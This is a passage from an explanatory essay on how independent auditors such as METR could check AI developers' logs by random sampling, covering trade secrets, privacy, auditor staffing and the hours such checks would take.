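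The argument about trade secrets has some merit for evidence that describes how to train a better model, but it is much weaker for a count of approvals. A competitor would learn nothing about training methods from "We checked 299 entries and found no false approvals", so Anthropic or any other developer could let an auditor publish that result in full. A sampling audit of benchmark scores would be harder to publish if the scores were secret.

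Privacy is a harder problem. Even METR's employee-level access excludes customer data, so METR can't use it to check customers' token bills or the responses they received. If the developer committed to the log before a random draw, it would have to open only the selected entries, which would reduce the exposure. To check bills, the auditor can ask customers to share their own files instead of using the developer's, as in Artola Velasco and colleagues' token audit. A few hundred opened emails could still contain personal details about people outside the company who never agreed to an audit.

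### Too few auditors

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organization has struggled to hire enough researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, small teams find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

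Random sampling partly answers Krell, because every entry has a chance of selection, even in areas the auditors would never otherwise have reached. It also takes relatively little time. At five minutes per entry, 299 checks take about 25 hours and a polling audit of 9,200 actions takes about 770 hours. METR's November assessment took roughly 1,100 working hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

These hours cover only the checking. Someone also has to learn how the developer's logs work, write the counting rule, find independent records and settle disputes. An auditor must repeat most of this work for each new company, and perhaps whenever a developer changes its software. Sampling also covers only one figure at a time, so METR's staff would still have to read the internal documents that worry Krell.
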